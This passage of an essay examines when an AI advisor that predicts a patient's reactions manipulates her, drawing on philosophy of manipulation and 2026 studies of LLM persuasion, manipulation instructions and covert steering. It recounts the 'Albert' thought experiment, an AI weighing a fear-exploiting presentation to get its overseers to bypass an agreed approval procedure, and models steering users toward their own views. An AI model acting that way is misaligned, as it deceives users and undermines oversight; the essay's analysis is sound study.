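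The customer can therefore no longer complain that Carolyn considered the effects of her layout, but he can still complain that she arranged it to sell him more crisps. Likewise, the revised argument does not justify an advisor that leads Ana to surgery because the hospital earns more from operations. An advisor that leads her there because she has said she wants the tumour out may be easier to defend, but that defence needs a separate argument.

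To choose its words, the advisor needs some view of what would be a good choice for the person it advises. Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that we cannot regard a choice as flawed and in need of correction without a standard of correctness. Grüne-Yanoff criticizes libertarian paternalism's standard in *Old wine in new casks*, arguing that its ideas of welfare respect neither the subjectivity nor the plurality of people's values. That criticism could be right even if influence is inevitable.

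### Does prediction make all advice manipulative?

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from inevitability, that a sufficiently good predictor always manipulates. The claim appears in *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, an online forum discussion about an imaginary AI called Albert. Albert's programmers have agreed not to let it improve itself faster without approval from an oversight committee. Albert discovers a rival AI that is improving quickly and decides that the programmers should speed up Albert's development at once.

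Albert prepares an accurate and transparent presentation, but predicts that the programmers will respond to it by following the agreed procedure. It then prepares a second version that uses phrases echoing horror films they have seen and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts that this version will get them to agree immediately. The question is which version it should show them.

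The commenter VAuroch argues that someone who can reliably predict your reactions "cannot help but manipulate you". On this view, even giving you information influences your actions in a known way, "and therefore is manipulation". Showing slides instead of plain text would also count if Albert foresaw that you would respond differently to them.

Ben is a counterexample to the first step. The advisor can predict his reaction to every message, yet none of them influences his choice. Ana's choice does depend on the message, so the advisor has foreseen influence over her. But the inference from foreseen influence to manipulation, introduced by "therefore", is unsupported. If you warn a driver that the bridge ahead has collapsed, you can be almost certain that she will stop, and she would not have stopped otherwise. Yet it would be strange to call this manipulation.

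VAuroch may be using "manipulation" for any influence that someone predicts. A reply to another forum post, *realized this is basically just a behaviorist genie*, distinguishes two senses of the word. The technical sense includes teaching people or curing their addictions at their request. The bad sense is making someone do something without their knowing that you are pushing them towards it. The advisor does manipulate Ana in the technical sense, but that alone doesn't give her a reason to complain. She would have one if it manipulated her in the bad sense, but its ability to predict her isn't enough to show that it does.

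Treating the two senses as one also makes it harder to object to Albert's second presentation, because if the accurate version is manipulation too, the programmers can't prefer it on the grounds that the frightening version is manipulative. VAuroch was defending manipulation when it keeps people from making a decision they would regret. Another participant observed, more usefully, that an AI able to anticipate people's responses so well should also be unusually good at explaining its reasons to them.

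### What changes when the prediction is about one person

Ivanković and Moles set a low standard for Carolyn's predictions. She needs a good record of predicting which option a change will promote most and which it will impede most, but she can make occasional mistakes and need not put numbers on her forecasts. For example, in a community of mostly meat-eaters, she puts a vegan dish in the second most prominent place because she expects some customers to notice and resist if she puts it in the most prominent one. Someone with few options may need even less expertise. A prison warden meets the standard if he has only red and green paint and good evidence that one rouses prisoners and the other calms them.

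These predictions are all about groups. Carolyn cannot predict what the customer who complained will eat, because she doesn't know his tastes or the values that guide his choices. Ivanković and Moles compare her to the designers of a casino, who can expect most gamblers to lose money but cannot predict whether a particular person will pull the lever on a slot machine.

An advisor with only this kind of knowledge might know that giving survival figures leads to more operations overall, as it did with the doctors in the experiment described earlier. But it would make the same forecast for both patients, so it would not know that its wording could change Ana's treatment but not Ben's.

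Group forecasts can fail to show any of the advisor's control, as they would with the hundred patients in the earlier example. The advisor can use individual forecasts to identify the patients whose treatment depends on the message and choose which message to send them, though the forecasts don't make any patient easier to influence.

Individual prediction also takes away one of Carolyn's defences. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff point out that people differ so much that almost any nudge will push some of them against their own preferences. Carolyn can reply that one layout has to serve everyone. An advisor talking to Ana alone can't use that excuse if it leads her to a treatment that suits most patients but not her. Sunstein has suggested personalised nudges as a remedy for this problem. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff reply that these require a lot of information about people's preferences, which may include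 a preference for keeping such information private.

The post *realized this is basically just a behaviorist genie* treats an AI's detailed knowledge of people as the source of the danger. Its author thinks a simple request is fine, but that using a complete model of someone's mind to choose words that make them do exactly what you want crosses an important line. People can usually limit what others know about them by limiting contact, but an advanced AI might learn far more from seemingly innocuous conversations, or infer it from a few other people. The author therefore suggests restricting how detailed an AI's models of people can be, perhaps with exceptions for tasks such as finding out what is causing someone's depression.

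Such a restriction would reduce the advisor's control over Ana, but it could also make the advisor less helpful. The knowledge that lets it predict which figures will lead her to choose surgery may also let it predict which explanation she will misunderstand. The post makes an exception for depression, a case where people sometimes want an advisor to know them well.

Individual prediction also makes it less clear whether the revised argument applies. Carolyn has a few layouts and can predict the effects of them all. An AI advisor could write thousands of true messages to Ana, but might have forecasts for only the three drafts it has considered. Ivanković and Moles discuss a similar case, in which Bridget can predict the effects of several arrangements but not of others. They say that inevitability does not apply to her, because she could still pick an arrangement without knowing its effects.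 The advisor could likewise send a message it has no forecast for, so it could not tell Ana that it had to pick a known effect.

On this view, the advisor could acquire Carolyn's excuse by forecasting the effects of every other message as well, which seems a strange way to answer Ana's complaint. Carolyn cannot easily forget what she knows about cafeterias, but an advisor that has to compute each forecast may be able to avoid making it. If it chooses to forecast how its words will affect Ana, it can hardly claim that it could not help knowing.

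## How well current AI advisors predict and move people

Nobody has shown that an existing system can do what the advisor in Ana's case does. To judge how far off current systems are, it helps to distinguish between predicting how a person will react, changing what the person believes or does, and favouring one's own view. A system can do any of these without the others. The imaginary advisor could predict Ben's choice but not change it. A leaflet influences some of its readers without predicting anything. A doctor who praises surgery to every patient favours it even if no patient listens.

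### Predicting one person's reaction

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested prediction on real conversations. Their dataset, PUPPET, covers 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The researchers gave GPT-4o one of six sets of instructions. Four contained a hidden aim that was either harmful, such as promoting risky spending, or meant to benefit people. Three of the six also told GPT-4o to use the participant's personal profile.

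Shen and colleagues then gave four models the transcript, the statement and the first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o, with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B in between. The predictions were therefore somewhat informative but not accurate. GPT-4o missed the second rating by 14 points on average. Always predicting "no change" would have missed by about 16, because ratings moved that much on average, up or down. The other three models did little or no better than this baseline. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores clearly helped only DeepSeek.

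These models had an easier task in one respect than a predictive advisor would, because they read the whole conversation, including the participant's replies. The advisor must make its forecast before it sends anything, and it must also forecast reactions to messages it will never send. PUPPET can't test forecasts about unsent messages, because each participant had only one conversation.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, came closer to testing different messages on the same person. On the forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that change their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5, to play the poster and judge each reply separately. The models were wrong 41 to 46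 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Replies that brought in new material tended to be more persuasive to people, but the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post.

These models knew the poster only from a single post. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a richer description of the person helps only a little. They point out that a model can look accurate about individuals when it is really predicting the average. Suppose people rate jazz at 60 out of 100 on average, and Ana rates it at 75. A model that answers 60 for everybody will often be fairly close, but it uses no information about Ana. A better test is whether the model can predict that her rating is 15 points above the average.

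Across four datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8 and 10.8 percent of the variation in how far people differed from the average answer. In one dataset, giving GPT-4.1 a description based on a person's earlier survey answers raised the figure from 0.1 to 4.4 percent. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. In all four datasets, guessing the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than using the model.

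People's answers are partly random, and no forecaster could predict that part. But when one group answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61 percent of the variation in how they differed from the average was stable. Most of what the models missed was therefore predictable in principle. A person's earlier answer to the same question predicted their later answer much better than anything the models inferred from a description. This is little help in advising Ana, who has never had to choose a cancer treatment.

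An advisor could also learn from how other people reacted. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to the records behind the descriptions, together with other participants' answers to each question. It explained two to three times as much of the individual variation as the language model did, but only 9 percent in one dataset and 15 percent in another. A company with millions of conversations might therefore predict individuals better than these tests suggest.

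Past behaviour also improves predictions slightly. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) recorded the choices of 591 people on tasks such as picking between gambles or dividing money, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. The model predicted better than general-purpose models and Centaur, an earlier model trained on human decisions, but its error was only about 1 to 6 percent lower than the best rival's. For personality questionnaires, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that predictions mostly stayed close to the average, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

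An advisor could also rehearse messages on a simulated person. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people who reported their belief after every message. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted early and then drifted partly back. Language models told to play such a person behaved differently. An AI judge gave them about 64 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and 81 for a simulator that explicitly tracked related beliefs. But a simulator could seem human and still react differently from Ana, and an advisor that rehearsed on it would then draw wrong conclusions about her.

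Models predict groups much better than individuals. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. Newer models tended to do better. Carolyn has this kind of group-level knowledge about her customers. The individual tests by Shen, Ahn and Chen did not include GPT-6 Astra, so they may understate what the newest models can do.

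In the earlier example of a hundred patients, an advisor aiming for as many operations as possible got 50 with one message for everyone and 80 with perfect forecasts. It would get 56 if it picked the right message for six in ten of the patients whose choice depends on the message, roughly the accuracy of the best model on ChangeMyView. This is only an illustration, since the forum task is different. Still, weak individual forecasts seem to add something to an advisor's control, though far less than perfect ones would.

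### Moving beliefs and choices

An advisor can move people without predicting each of them well. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, US and India. Participants considered a public policy, or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. The researchers chose a side to argue for in each case. About a third of participants read cards biased towards that side. Another third talked to Gemini, which had instructions to persuade them without deceiving them. For the rest, Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative techniques.

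The table gives the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the researchers' counts. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the opposite side. "Strengthened view" covers people who began neutral or on the assigned side and moved at least half the remaining distance towards it.

| Outcome | Biased cards | Gemini told to persuade | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
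| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: invested a cash bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: donated to a campaign | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: strengthened view | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

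Akbulut and colleagues report these differences as odds ratios, which divide the odds of an outcome after talking to Gemini by the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. When Gemini had instructions to manipulate, the ratio for strengthening a view was 4.76 in finance but only 1.04 in health. The ratio for investing the bonus was 1.52. The differences in donations and in payments for supplements could easily have been due to chance.

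These figures compare Gemini with cards that were also biased, rather than with no advice. That makes the finance result more impressive, but it also complicates the comparison between topics. The health cards were reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, so Gemini was measured against a stronger baseline there. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics.

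Participants invested the bonus in the strategy they had already chosen, so a higher investment rate may show that Gemini made them more confident in their decision, whatever it was. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody had a long-standing preference between them. People may be harder to move about investments they already own. However, some of Moore and colleagues' participants chose a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and GPT-5 moved their stated beliefs more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did.

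Gemini did this without reliable forecasts for each participant. As in targeted selection, it was instructed to argue for a particular view, and it could adjust its arguments as the person replied. But it had no table of responses like the one for Ana and Ben. A company that wanted to sell risky funds could use the same method on every customer.

### Advice that left donations unchanged

An experiment with a less one-sided advisor had a different result. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding decision about how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some discussed it with nobody. The analysis covered 572 people,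 including those who gave the advice.

Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. Advice may still have had an effect, because the data are consistent with anything from AI advice lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1. The lack of a clear effect is still striking, because participants rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisors.

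Both results can hold, probably mainly because Gemini had a side to argue for and ChatGPT did not. Maier and colleagues told ChatGPT only that someone would ask for advice about a donation. When it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as human advisors' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked how it would divide the £97 prize itself, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it mostly fitted its advice to what the person already wanted, and it affirmed the person's plan in 87 percent of chats, compared with 47 percent for human advisors.

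The experiments also measured different outcomes. People can change a stated view about an invented fund without losing money, but donating means giving up prize money. Even with Gemini arguing for a side, the share of participants who donated in the policy experiment rose only from 12 to 15 percent, so the two experiments' donation results are fairly consistent. To find out how much the advisor's goal matters, researchers could repeat the lottery with one ChatGPT instructed to raise donations and another instructed to lower them.

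Individual decisions could also change without changing the average. Two people who talked to ChatGPT cut their planned donation by more than £70, though they might have changed their minds anyway. Both experiments lasted only a single session, so they cannot show what happens when people come to rely on an advisor over time.

### Manipulative wording and actual influence

In the PUPPET conversations, an advisor's wording was a poor guide to its influence. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with several published methods for detecting manipulation and deception, and found that scores for manipulative tactics had almost no relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

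The policy conversations with Gemini support the same conclusion. When Gemini was instructed to manipulate, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one of eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 8.8 percent without those instructions. But it changed people's views about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change, perhaps because they put people off or because Gemini used them more on people who were already resisting.

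A conversation can therefore look manipulative without influencing anyone, or influence someone greatly while looking harmless, so detecting manipulative techniques and measuring their influence are separate tasks. Failure doesn't make such a technique acceptable, because trying to frighten someone into a decision may wrong them even if it doesn't work.

### Leaning towards the model's own view

ChatGPT's advice about donations differed greatly from the choice it made when asked directly. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) measured such gaps in six models, using 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI. The researchers first made each model pick a side. Then, in fresh conversations, they posed as a user who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking the question through.

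Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score meant that the reply supported the side the tested model had picked. Let *a* be the score when the user leans towards the model's side, and *b* the score when the user leans against it. The two measures are then:

- own influence = (*a* + *b*) / 2, which shows how far the replies favour the model's side whatever the user thinks
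- ask influence = (*a* − *b*) / 2, which shows how far the replies follow the user

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the view that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who agreed scored +1.5. When a user disagreed, it suggested that their view was "probably too absolute", and that reply scored +2. For this pair, own influence is 1.75 and ask influence is −0.25, so the advice leaned towards the model's side for both users.

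The models differed sharply on public policy. Grok 4.6 had the highest own influence, at 1.52, and an ask influence of 1.41. All its replies about cancelling student debt began with "No", whichever side the user favoured. Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, with an own influence of 0.30 and an ask influence of 3.04. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-5.6 Terra behaved similarly. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B scored low on both measures because they reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet.

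When the researchers asked for the best case for a given view, all six models argued either side at nearly full strength, so the differences in their advice did not arise because some models couldn't argue for the other side. Pradhan and colleagues infer that training determines how much of a model's own position enters its advice. Every model also pushed its own view more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas as on public policy.

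An advisor whose own opinion has little influence on users is not necessarily neutral. Ministral would argue for student debt relief to a supporter and against it to an opponent. It would not impose its own opinion on either user, but each might become more certain without having heard a serious objection.

Of the replies that criticised only the user's position, 85 percent did not present any view as the model's own. Sonnet presented a view as its own in 42 percent of such replies and Muse in none. Replies criticised the user's position 46 percent of the time when the model had picked the other side, compared with 16 percent otherwise. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering. The word "covert" fits some cases better than others, because a user who reads Grok's "No" can see that it disagrees even if it never calls the answer its opinion.

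A model's internal activity can reflect its position even when its replies hardly show it. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to tell whether the user's view matched the side the model had picked. On public policy, the probe was right 88 percent of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53 percent, even though Ministral's replies mostly followed the user's view.

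The researchers also pushed the internal activity of the three open models away from the side each had picked. Qwen's replies went from favouring its own side (+1.29) to opposing it (−1.76). Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely moved on the moral questions. A random push of the same strength did not have this effect. At full strength, about half of Ministral's replies were garbled, but a weaker push moved the rest in the same direction. This is fairly good evidence that the signal affects the advice in two of the models, though it may partly reflect something broader than agreement with the user.

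Despite their names, own influence and ask influence describe the models' text, not its effect on readers. No users read these replies and then made a choice, so a reply with an own influence of 4 might change nobody's mind. A lean also doesn't show that a model chose its reply for its predicted effect on the user. Grok may say "No" to student debt relief because it would give anyone that answer, without predicting what the user will then think. The probe detected whether the model agreed with the user, not what the model expected the user to choose.

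## Criteria that judge how the influence works on the person

The experiments show how much an advisor can sway people, but not whether doing so wrongs them. Many philosophers try to settle that by examining how the message leads to the choice. They count an influence as manipulation if the person cannot see it, if it bypasses their reasoning, or if it gives them a false belief or a misplaced feeling. Ana is a hard case for any of these views because the advisor tells her only the truth, and someone with cancer can reasonably take hope from a survival figure or be frightened by a mortality figure.

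Some of these philosophers use "manipulation" for a kind of influence that is usually wrong but sometimes justified, as when an interrogator plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a bomb. Ana's case involves no such emergency, so if the advisor manipulates her in their sense, she probably has a legitimate complaint.

### Influence that the person cannot see

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which they explain as influencing people in a way they aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation.

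The definition works well for a fitness app described in Susser's *Invisible Influence* (2019). When the app detects that someone has walked less than usual, it shows them a graph of the decline next to a list of ten healthy work habits. One item on the list is an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. The user thinks it is health advice, so they don't treat it with the suspicion they would bring to a sales pitch. Susser argues that such influence threatens autonomy because it leads people to act for reasons they don't understand and therefore can't endorse.

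Susser also asks what would happen if a cafeteria arranged its food differently for every customer, as many websites in effect do. Ana is like one of those customers. She sees only one message and cannot find out what the other possible messages would have led her to do.

But she can see the message itself, so it is not obvious what the advisor has hidden from her. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the definition is of little use until one specifies this. The verdict on Ana's messages depends heavily on the answer:

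| What Ana would have to be able to notice | The advisor's message | The same figures in the clinic's brochure |
|---|---|---|
| The figures | Open | Open |
| That other figures would have changed her choice | Hidden | Hidden |
| That the sender foresaw her choice | Hidden | Nothing to notice |
| That the sender picked the figures to produce that choice | Hidden, if it did | Nothing to notice |

If an influence is hidden whenever Ana is unaware that other figures would have changed her choice, then all four of the advisor's messages are hidden influences, but so is the brochure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum avoid this result by counting only influence that someone intends to hide. By that standard, an advisor manipulates Ana if it sends her survival figures and conceals its purpose, but not if it sends everyone the same figures as its standard text. The order in which the advisor describes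 the treatments doesn't affect her choice, so it has no influence to hide there.

Klenk argues that the hidden influence criterion counts too much as manipulation, because many ordinary decisions come from mental processes that people never notice, and nobody thinks this is sinister. It also misses some manipulation, because people can be fully aware of a manipulative influence. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing, and buyers may know exactly why. A website may make cancelling a subscription so tedious that customers give up, even though they can see what the company is doing.

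Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum deny that open pressure is manipulation, because someone who recognises a guilt trip can weigh it like any other consideration. If they give in, they have either acted for a bad reason or had no real alternative. This argument is more convincing for guilt trips than for framing effects. Ana may know that mortality figures make people more fearful of surgery without knowing how much of her own fear comes from the wording, so she can't simply discount that part.

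Other philosophers think that manipulators hide their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample, a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone without hiding what they want.

Klenk also worries that this criterion shifts responsibility to the victim. If only hidden influence counts as manipulation, the natural remedy is to train people to spot it, when it would be better to regulate those who do it. An advisor might likewise tell Ana that wording affects people's choices and then carry on as before. Experiments on disclosure can test whether such a warning would make her any less responsive to the figures.

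Hiddenness is therefore better as a warning sign than as a definition. Ana has good reason to be suspicious if the advisor conceals its purpose, but hiddenness gives no basis for choosing between the survival messages and the mortality messages.

### Influence that gets round reasoning

The strictest version of this criterion counts influence as manipulation only if it produces behaviour without any reasoning by the person. A subliminal message to drink Coke would be an example if subliminal messages worked as well as people imagine. This version excludes all of the advisor's messages, since Ana reads the figures, thinks about them and chooses. But it would also exclude guilt trips, which succeed only if the victim thinks about what they have done, along with most of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

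*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) proposes a looser test, under which an attempt to influence people is manipulative to the degree that it fails to "sufficiently engage" their ability to reflect and deliberate. Sunstein leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose. A sign warning drivers about deer is clearly acceptable and a subliminal advertisement clearly isn't, but a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages could go either way. He treats framing a problem to provoke a desired response as a lesser degree of manipulation, because it triggers automatic thinking without bypassing deliberation altogether.

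Sunstein thinks it is hard to complain of manipulation when somebody is just providing facts, but he makes an exception for a true disclosure that focuses people's attention on one of many aspects of a situation. For example, opponents of compulsory labels on genetically modified food can plausibly argue that the labels alarm people when there is no objective reason for alarm.

All four of the advisor's messages fall somewhat short on this test because each gives the results in only one form. The omission matters because Ana is choosing a cancer treatment, she has time to think, and the advisor could easily give her both figures. It would hardly matter in a trivial choice. If the advisor knows that seeing only one figure will decide her choice, it probably hasn't engaged her judgement sufficiently. This objection applies equally to the survival and mortality messages.

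Sunstein's test also limits what Ana can demand. If the advisor gives her both figures, explains that they describe the same results, and answers all her questions, it is hard to see how it could engage her judgement much more. This holds even though the advisor may still foresee her choice, and different wording might have changed it.

Sunstein has since changed his wording. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". In an interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he calls it a form of trickery that fails to treat people with this kind of respect. He tells the interviewer that he will be terribly sad if people don't like his book, and that he has two children and two dogs and doesn't know how he will cope.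 He then says that this was manipulation.

The new wording could change the verdict on Ana's case. If manipulation requires trickery, giving her a true survival figure in plain language may not count as manipulation, even if a fuller answer would have engaged her judgement better. But an advisor could give her plenty to think about and still fail to respect her judgement, if it had already settled on a treatment for her and chose its words only to get her to accept it.

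### When the person's reasoning works properly

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that manipulators need not bypass or subvert anyone's reasoning. One of his examples closely resembles Ana's case. Ms Jackson is 90 and wants treatment for a curable illness, though she probably has less than six months to live. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it, because he thinks another patient would benefit more, but he doesn't want to upset her by saying so. He knows she would insist on the treatment if he told her that 90 percent of patients survive it. Instead, he tells her truthfully that 10 percent do not, and she decides it is too risky.

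The doctor has not made Ms Jackson too panicked to think, so Gorin considers a wider meaning of "subvert". In this sense, the doctor subverts her reasoning by exploiting an existing flaw in it, which prevents it from serving her aims. She wants any treatment that might extend her life, but the wording leads her to refuse one.

It is less clear that either kind of figure would subvert Ana's reasoning in this sense, because we don't know whether surgery or radiation would serve her aims better. Her choice changes when the same results are worded differently, so something other than the results must be affecting it. But we can't tell from this inconsistency between her responses to survival and mortality figures which response is a mistake. Perhaps neither is, if the treatments are about equally good for her.

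Ms Jackson's doctor can't defend himself by saying he had to give her the figures in some form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this kind of defence with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a packed subway train. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

A framing effect can also help someone reason. Gorin imagines a severely depressed patient who finds it hard to act on her own considered judgement, and a doctor who words the options to make this easier. Gorin still calls this manipulation but doesn't think the doctor does anything wrong. The philosopher Jason Hanna would reach a similar moral verdict for a different reason, since he suggests that manipulation, or at least some types of it, uses nonrational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On either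 view, the verdict depends on how the wording affects the particular patient, and two patients could respond to the same words in opposite ways.

Klenk adds that bypassing conscious reasoning is often harmless. People usually believe what a credible source tells them without working through the evidence, and this doesn't normally mean the source has manipulated them. This is especially important for advisors, because Ana would get little benefit from asking if she had to check every survival figure herself before relying on it.

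### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996) looks instead at the mental states that an influence produces. He defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate" the norms that apply to each kind of state. By these norms, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and people should not pay excessive attention to something that is less relevant to their choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account of manipulation but goes on to reject it.

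One advantage of Noggle's account is that it doesn't treat every appeal to emotion as suspect. If you warn a driver about a collapsed bridge, she may be terrified, but her terror fits the facts. In Shakespeare's play, by contrast, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The account also explains why guilt trips are manipulative even when completely open, since they make people feel guiltier than they should.

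The advisor gives Ana no false beliefs about either treatment, so any fault must lie in her attention or her emotions. She might dwell too much on the deaths after seeing mortality figures, or too little after seeing survival figures. Both messages describe the same results, so her level of fear is unlikely to be exactly right after both. But nobody can say precisely how frightened a person should be of a one-in-ten chance of death. Her reactions to both messages could be reasonable and still lead her to different treatments.

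This is easier to see when each option has an important advantage. Suppose the advisor gives Ana all the relevant facts but can say more about either the chance of survival or the weeks of recovery. She would choose surgery if the advisor dwelt on survival, and radiation if it dwelt on recovery. Both subjects deserve her attention, and her hopes and fears about both are justified. On Noggle's account, she then has no reason to complain about either emphasis, even though the advisor knows that its emphasis will decide the matter. The closer the decision is, the more likely this becomes, because a small and reasonable change in attention is enough to change her choice.

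Philosophers also disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's original account, whether an influence is manipulative depends on whether the influencer regards the resulting mental state as faulty. An advisor that sincerely believed survival figures gave patients the right perspective could therefore send them to Ana without manipulating her. Another advisor that sincerely believed the same of mortality figures could send her those without manipulating her either, even though the two would lead her to different treatments. Other philosophers say that the state must be objectively faulty, but applying their version requires knowing how much fear is appropriate.

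Gorin objects that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants the victim to do something the victim has good reason to do. Noggle could answer that his definition is about the beliefs, desires and emotions that lead to a choice, which can be faulty even if the choice is good. For example, a doctor might exaggerate a patient's risk to get her to take a drug she needs. The patient would benefit, but she would have acted on a false belief.

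Noggle later broadened the account to define manipulation as inducing a mistake. Mistakes include acting against one's own better judgement, as people may when somebody wears them down by nagging. The change doesn't affect the verdict on Ana, who acts on her judgement whichever figures she sees.

Klenk raises a different objection that is more relevant to AI. Companies often test several versions of a web page and let software adopt whichever gets the most sales. The winning version may be highly manipulative even though nobody intended to trick anyone. Klenk therefore proposes asking whether the method was chosen out of concern for showing people their reasons. This test concerns how the message was chosen rather than its effect on the person. To keep the focus on the person, one could instead drop Noggle's requirement of an attempt and ask only whether the page leaves customers with faulty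 beliefs or feelings.

### Sound arguments chosen for their effect

Suppose the advisor has ten sound arguments for surgery and ten for radiation. It predicts that one of the arguments for surgery will persuade Ana, so it sends her that one. She can see the argument and explain how it changed her mind. The argument appeals to her reason and gives her no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings about the treatments. This seems to pass all three tests, unless the reason for selecting the argument also has to be visible.

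Gorin thinks that influencing someone through rational argument could still be manipulation. In one of his examples, James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living without God, so James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. One could reply that James exploited Jacques's existing, faulty belief that life without God is worthless.

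Another of Gorin's examples avoids this reply. In it, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but they have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. Gorin says that if you later found the plan in their journal, you could reasonably judge that they had been manipulating you all along.

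This seems right, but it counts against any criterion that considers only the effect on the person. An honest friend with no such plan could have given you exactly the same advice, with the same effect on your beliefs and choices, and you would have had nothing to complain about. Defenders of these criteria could say that the manipulation would have begun only with the lie, but that would seem strange to someone who had just read the journal.

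Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines what happens when a persuader uses good arguments but leaves something out. He calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

1. The persuader wants to convince someone of a conclusion.
2. The persuader sincerely thinks the conclusion is true and justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
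4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out for fear that it will mislead them.
5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

Breakey thinks this is usually wrong because it fails a "sunlight test", meaning the persuader can't explain the method to the other person and still expect it to work. A defence lawyer doesn't meet the fifth condition, since everyone expects a lawyer to present one side. People who ask an AI system for advice normally expect a more balanced answer.

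Giving Ana survival figures without mortality figures doesn't clearly meet the conditions either, because anyone who knows that 90 of 100 patients survive can work out that 10 die. Leaving out the side effects of surgery so that she will choose it does meet them, if the advisor believes surgery is right for her. Breakey doesn't count merely putting some evidence first or giving it more space as rational manipulation, since nobody has unlimited time to make a case. But he adds that this excuse gets weaker in long or repeated discussions. An AI advisor can write at any length, so its main excuse for brevity is the limit on how much Ana can read.

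A one-sided choice of arguments can also give Ana a false belief about the advice itself. She will probably assume that the advisor mentioned whatever matters most. If it instead mentioned whatever would persuade her, she is mistaken, even if everything in the message is true. Noggle's account can explain what went wrong in that case, but not if the advisor also gives her the strongest arguments for radiation and tells her how it decided what to emphasise. Such an advisor could pass all three tests while still choosing its emphasis by its predicted effect.

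### What current rules prohibit

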